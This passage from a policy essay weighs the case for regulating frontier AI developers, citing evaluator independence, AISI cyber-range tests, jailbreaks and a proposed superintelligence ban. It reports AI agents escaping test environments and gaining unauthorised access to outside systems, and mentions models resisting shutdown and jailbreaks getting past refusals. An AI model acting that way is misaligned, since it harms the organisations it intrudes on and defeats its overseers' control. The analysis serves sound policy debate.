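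- independent directors, and not the managers, hire and pay the auditor;
- a separate board, funded by fees on public companies and brokers, inspects the auditors.

The ban on consulting would have forced Accenture to choose between evaluating Anthropic and doing business with it. The rule on jobs would slow the movement of staff that Karpf predicts. Rotation is harder to copy, because very few organisations can assess a frontier model. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Rotating individual evaluators would be possible now, but rotating organisations would require more of them.

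Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and evaluation, more disclosure, stricter ethics rules and better access for civil society. That funding could come from a common pool. Tech Policy Press published a plan for an AI Assessment Fund that frontier developers would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, would convene the founders and provide the first money. A pool makes an evaluator less likely to lose a contract over a harsh report, but only if the companies that pay into it do not also choose the evaluators.

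An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much evaluators' independence could matter. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to study 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For a randomly chosen group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors through the pool. Measuring pollution is also far easier than judging whether an AI model might deceive its developer.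 Still, the auditors became more honest without new laws or instruments, after the factories stopped choosing and paying them.

Even a well-designed system of private evaluators needs officials who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Wei and colleagues therefore also recommend building technical expertise inside government. The main obstacle in the United States is pay. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out at about half of what Karpf saw Anthropic offering beginners. Congress has addressed this problem before by letting the Securities and Exchange Commission and several banking regulators set higher salaries to compete with the firms they supervise.

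## Do frontier models need rules of their own?

Independent auditors are worth their cost only if frontier models need special oversight. That need depends on how the models behave, not on who first proposed the rules, and much of the evidence comes from tests and accidents in 2025 and 2026.

### Why the duty would fall on developers

Anderljung and colleagues set out the standard argument in 2023. They thought rules for particular settings, such as policing or power supply, were useful but would leave some of the most severe risks uncovered because of three problems.

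"Frontier AI Regulation" describes several problems, including the "unexpected capabilities problem." A model's average error falls smoothly as its developer adds training compute, but its ability at a specific task, such as unscrambling words, sometimes jumps. Researchers dispute how many of these jumps are real and how many result from the way testers score the task. Users also discover abilities after release. For example, they found that a language model solves more problems when asked to reason step by step.

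The deployment safety problem is that safeguards fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals.

Capabilities also spread, which Anderljung and colleagues called the proliferation problem. Running a copy of a frontier model costs little, even though training one is very expensive. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the parameters of its first Llama model, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. A Stanford group then trained Llama on answers from an OpenAI model to try to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600.

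Together these problems limit what rules on uses can do. A banking regulator can tell banks how to use a model, but no regulator supervises ransomware gangs. Before release, only the developer has the model. The developer can test it, delay it, add safeguards and protect it from theft, and outsiders can help only if the developer lets them. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That is the developer when nobody outside the company has seen a dangerous ability. The argument fails if testing misses the danger or if somebody else could prevent the harm more cheaply, so it depends on the facts about each kind of risk.

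### Simulated attacks on company networks

The best evidence comes from hacking tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no models to sell. AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and has models try to break into them. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the results on two earlier ranges, and *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the counts for the newest and hardest range, Zero Energy.

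| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a corporate network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system, 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a hardened network with no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
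| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy simulates a firm that does sensitive commercial research. The model starts on a machine connected to the network but has no login details. AISI tells it to recover the stored password code of the chief administrator account in the research department and gives it no hints. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

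AISI published these results on 1 December with a long list of caveats:

- it had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking;
- no security staff were watching the network or responding to alarms;
- one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation;
- a wrongly configured router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of their reach at the start.

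Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

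The test is good evidence for part of the unexpected capabilities problem. AISI's specialists spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. AISI had underestimated progress before. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

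But testing can still find a danger that forecasts missed. OpenAI itself had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. In the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI's findings support the rating for both Astra models. OpenAI found the capability by testing, which favours a duty to test but is weak evidence for the more worrying claim that dangerous abilities will slip past the tests.

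AISI's work on safeguards is evidence of the deployment safety problem, though weaker evidence each year. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, AISI said it had found "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. The time its experts needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Protection varied widely between systems. AISI, quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, said the difference usually depended on how much effort and money the company had spent. A legal minimum would therefore have the most effect on the companies that spend the least on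 safeguards.

### Accidents before release

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested and had broken out of an isolated environment. OpenAI later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during evaluations. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error gave the model internet access.

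These accidents are the most direct answer to the view that law should regulate how people use AI. No customer was using the models to hire, lend or diagnose, so a law on uses could have applied only to the developer, which was just testing them. Hacking is already a crime, but criminal law generally requires that a person intended it. Hugging Face could perhaps have sued for negligence and won compensation, but a lawsuit would not require other developers to secure their test environments beforehand.

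The accidents do not show that a catastrophe is near. Nobody died, and no published estimate of the damage comes close to the $1 billion threshold in the American definitions. Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes in setting up a test, which a careful company could fix without a law. But several frontier companies made such mistakes within a few months, so relying on companies to be careful had not been enough.

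### The mixed evidence on biological weapons

Fear of biological weapons has shaped frontier laws as much as fear of hacking has, but the evidence for it is much less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. They attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

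Access to a model made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing the core tasks. Four people with a model (5.2 per cent) succeeded, compared with five (6.6 per cent) with only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet-only group. Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

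AISI reached a more alarming conclusion at about the same time. According to Transformer, AISI found that non-experts with access to a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only internet access. The two results are compatible because writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out. Lab skills such as keeping cells alive in a dish take practice, even with good instructions.

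Only nine people finished the trial, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and the models it used are more than a year old. It therefore doesn't prove that current models are safe. But lawmakers who wanted to restrict models for fear of biological attack would have to justify the law mainly as a precaution, while for a similar law on hacking they could cite attacks that models have carried out in tests.

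### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating frontier models as exceptional. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that a model may improve quickly in the laboratory, but organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A company that wants AI to run a chemical plant must first satisfy its engineers, insurers and inspectors.

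They also argue that a model cannot be made safe in isolation, because harm depends on context the model lacks. If somebody requests a persuasive email to an employee, the model has no way to distinguish a marketer from someone who wants to steal a password. Email filters, web browsers and banks are better places to stop the fraud. Anderljung and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the harmfulness of a model's action may depend almost entirely on context that is invisible during development.

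The argument fits many harms well. A landlord who rejects tenants because of their race does wrong whether he uses GPT-6 Astra, a spreadsheet or no tool at all, and housing law is the right remedy. The argument fits hacking less well, because the slowness that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes largely from cautious organisations, and a criminal gang has no inspectors to satisfy. They answer that defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Anderljung and colleagues also thought that AI might eventually help defenders more than attackers, if defenders could repair weaknesses fast enough.

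Haigh's advice after the Zero Energy test was almost entirely about defence of this kind. He said organisations should take systems off the internet if they do not need to be there, repair weaknesses within hours and replace equipment that nobody can patch. He admitted that only the urgency was new. He could explain that urgency because AISI had tested the models, and AISI could test them realistically because it had versions with the safeguards off. Access to developers' models can therefore improve the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

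The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reports, whistleblower protection and transparency about high-stakes systems. These measures overlap with the duties in the state frontier laws. They oppose licences and limits on open models, which they group together as "nonproliferation". They argue that such restrictions would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies, so a single failure could do more damage. Someone could accept their whole argument and still support California's SB 53, though probably not a power to block models.

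### What courts can do without new rules

Instead of writing new rules, lawmakers could rely on lawsuits to hold frontier developers responsible for the harm they cause. The main advantage is that courts judge actual harm, so nobody has to predict it. But plaintiffs usually have to show that the company knew or should have known of a danger, and the proof is in the company's files.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that companies have a reason to keep such proof out of their files. It quotes a legal guide that warns businesses about engineers who email a supervisor about a possible defect, because the email may help the other side "when a lawsuit arises". If the law requires every large developer to document its risk assessments, no company gains by staying ignorant, and a court can compare one developer's precautions with another's.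 These frontier rules would make liability work better, so there is no need to choose between the two.

In practice, the United States has not left frontier models to the courts. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe how the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, and how the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A critic who fears company influence should prefer a published rule to a private negotiation, where the public cannot see what a company offered or obtained.

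### How much evidence to wait for

In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047 partly because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz likewise argued that lawmakers should wait until they understood what risks AI adds beyond those of existing computer systems.

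Casper and colleagues reply that ignorance justifies delaying only some rules. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. If nobody knows whether an ingredient is harmful, a ban may be premature, but a label helps people find out. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules for AI, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

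The distinction is useful but less clear in practice, because an outside assessment required before release can delay a product much as a licence would. Casper and colleagues admit that information from process rules may also lead to stricter laws later. They do not see this as an objection, since lawmakers would be acting on evidence.

As of December 2026, the evidence of danger is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons. The statement by the members of Congress is now harder to defend for hacking, although tests differ from real attacks. Engadget attributes an outage of several days at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to an AI-powered hack, but does not indicate that a frontier model was responsible. For biological weapons, the statement is still a reasonable description of the published evidence on novices. A legislator following the evidence closely could therefore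 require assessments for both dangers but limit any power to block a model to the danger of hacking.

### Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

Even if some models need their own rules, a law needs a way to identify them. The usual method is a fixed threshold for training compute. Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research arm and had co-written the July 2023 paper with 23 others, criticised this method in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models now often outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier because developers use better data and training methods. She recommended a broader index of risk and thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes.

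Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one, shows how far a fixed number can miss. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Writing a token takes only the two operations per parameter that go into a prediction, while training takes all six:

Writing the text: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

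Training the small model: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³ FLOP

The total is 4.9 × 10²⁴, less than 5 per cent of the American threshold and about half the European one. The small model will not usually match its teacher at everything, but it may come close at one task, such as finding flaws in software. New York's legislators saw this problem, and the RAISE Act as they first passed it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the process cost more than $5 million.

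Users can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work for longer. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview's performance in an April 2026 test kept rising up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and expected it to rise further with more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If the model had 400 billion active parameters (OpenAI has not published the real figure), that run would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the American threshold. Training thresholds don't count these operations, even though they can determine whether an attack succeeds.

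But they cannot always make up for weaker training. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy on every attempt, while both newer models succeeded on every run they completed. The ability to solve it appeared with one generation of models, as one would expect if the case for frontier rules is right.

A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models built for a narrow purpose. Anderljung and colleagues describe a drug-discovery program that proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, when its makers set it to look for poisons. Their paper's proposal leaves such narrow systems to other laws, since anyone who builds a tool to design poisons knows what it is for.

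Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept most of these limits but still defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute is the best available first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and nobody can reduce it much without giving up capability. They would use it to choose which models to examine more closely, and then use tests to decide what safeguards each one needs. A law based only on test results would be more accurate, but somebody would first have to decide which of the thousands of new models to test.

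The consequences of wrongly covering a model depend on what the rules then require of its developer. Casper and colleagues note that a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork if the developer only has to register the model. A licensing requirement could keep a harmless product off the market. Hooker's criticism is therefore strongest against licensing, while Heim and Koessler's defence is strongest for disclosure and testing.

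Distillation and better methods let smaller training runs produce dangerous abilities, so a threshold meant to track danger would sometimes have to fall. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds but not lower them. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 also starts at 10²⁶ operations, but Congress Docket notes that the Secretary of Energy could write a different definition if Congress approved it.

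### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models limit what any frontier rule can achieve. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that they trail the frontier by four to six months, down from the six to ten it measured in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026, so an open model of similar ability could appear between January and March 2027. Haigh said more cautiously that this would probably happen during 2027. AISI has warned that the measured gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

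An open model's safeguards are easy to remove, and the model may have taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the American frontier laws would not have covered it. Several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and an American state has little power over them.

Frontier rules seem to have a modest use, although some people conclude that they are pointless. They can give a few months' warning, in which software companies can repair the flaws that a new model finds and hospitals can replace equipment they cannot protect. This warning can help a great deal, but only if defenders use the time. That supports early testing and prompt disclosure more than long restrictions on the leading models, which would outlast the lead they were meant to protect.

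### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could apply to any developer whose total spending on AI research and development is very high. This would avoid having to define a dangerous model. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves, including how it guards its secrets, what it does with unreleased models and whether it listens to its own safety staff. A rule about one model's training run affects this behavior only indirectly.

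Company-based rules suit the accidents of 2026, because a duty to contain AI agents during tests makes sense for a whole company, whatever the size of the model being tested. They would also cover a small model that OpenAI distilled from its own large one, but not a small firm that distilled a dangerous model from somebody else's.

American lawmakers have so far combined the two approaches. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists definitions of both a frontier model and a large frontier developer, as the state laws do. The heavier state duties apply only where both tests are met, so the gaps in each approach remain. A rich company's small distilled model isn't covered, and a poor company's enormous model gets only the lighter duties.

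A law that applied to any company that met either test would close those gaps, but it would also cover many companies that pose little danger, such as a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software. Legislators could limit the burden by imposing only inexpensive duties on the wider group. For example, they might require every covered company to report serious incidents, but require audits only for companies whose models do well on evaluations like AISI's.

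### Supporters with nothing to sell

Many supporters of frontier rules have no product to protect. If only the leading companies wanted these rules, that would be a reason for suspicion, though not a refutation. Casper and his co-authors are academics, and several rules on their list go further than anything in the state laws. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have joined a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. A draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes their statement.

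Politicians in both parties support such rules, including Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat. Doug Fiefia, also a Republican, proposed a frontier law in Utah against the wishes of his party's president. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties asked the chamber's leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight because AI agents had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Politicians have an interest in votes and donations, but that differs from the interest of a company selling a model.

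Polls find broad support for regulating AI, but most do not ask about frontier models. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 58 per cent of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent that it would go too far. In Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. Gallup's partner in that survey was a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, who had invested in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute asked more directly about superhuman AI in 2025, and about two-thirds of respondents said nobody should build it until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. But the institute campaigns for that policy and wrote the questions.

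Voters also worry about issues that frontier laws leave out. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and its partners in which 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. The polls show that the public would accept frontier rules, but not that it would prefer them to other rules.

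The opponents are just as mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor have no obvious commercial stake either. But Casper and colleagues found that a prominent 2024 article, which called for a high standard of evidence before strict AI rules, did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Meta's vice-president for AI research. Counting who has a stake does not favour either side by much, which is another reason to judge the rules by their likely effects.

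### The bill to ban superintelligence

The strictest frontier-focused proposal in Congress comes from two critics of the technology industry. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented the full bill on 23 September.

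*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy them. The department would monitor frontier systems from training onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. A company that broke the ban would face dissolution, and an individual would face up to 20 years in prison.

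The leading companies have not asked for anything like this. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. Casar replied the same night that blog posts were nice but laws were better, Common Dreams reports. But some of the companies' employees support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself.

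Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards to handle. The bill would have the government decide when that point had been reached, a decision the promises left to each company.

It has serious problems of its own, beginning with the definition. The first summary covered any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model might count as artificial general intelligence, so a prosecutor could have argued that it was already illegal. The version in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* covers only systems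 that *exceed* people in *most* domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. That is narrower, but a developer still could not be sure before training whether a model would be covered. The unexpected capabilities problem, which is the best argument for regulating frontier models, also makes it hard to punish people fairly for building one that turns out too capable.

Supporters of a ban reply that the same uncertainty undermines the milder alternatives. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that nobody knows how to reliably judge whether a model will be dangerous, so approving models one at a time is bound to fail. They warn that Amodei's plan could lead to "safety-washing or regulatory capture", with companies continuing as before but with official approval. David Sacks also predicted capture, but unlike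 them, he wanted less regulation.

The bill is unlikely to pass in anything like its present form. The Republicans who controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it showed little interest even in weaker rules, and Democrats alone will not have the votes to get it through the new Senate. But it shows that a bill can focus on frontier companies without being lenient toward them, although critics of frontier regulation often treat the two as the same. Sanders and Casar single out the same few companies as the state laws do, for much the same reasons, but propose penalties that could put those companies out of business.
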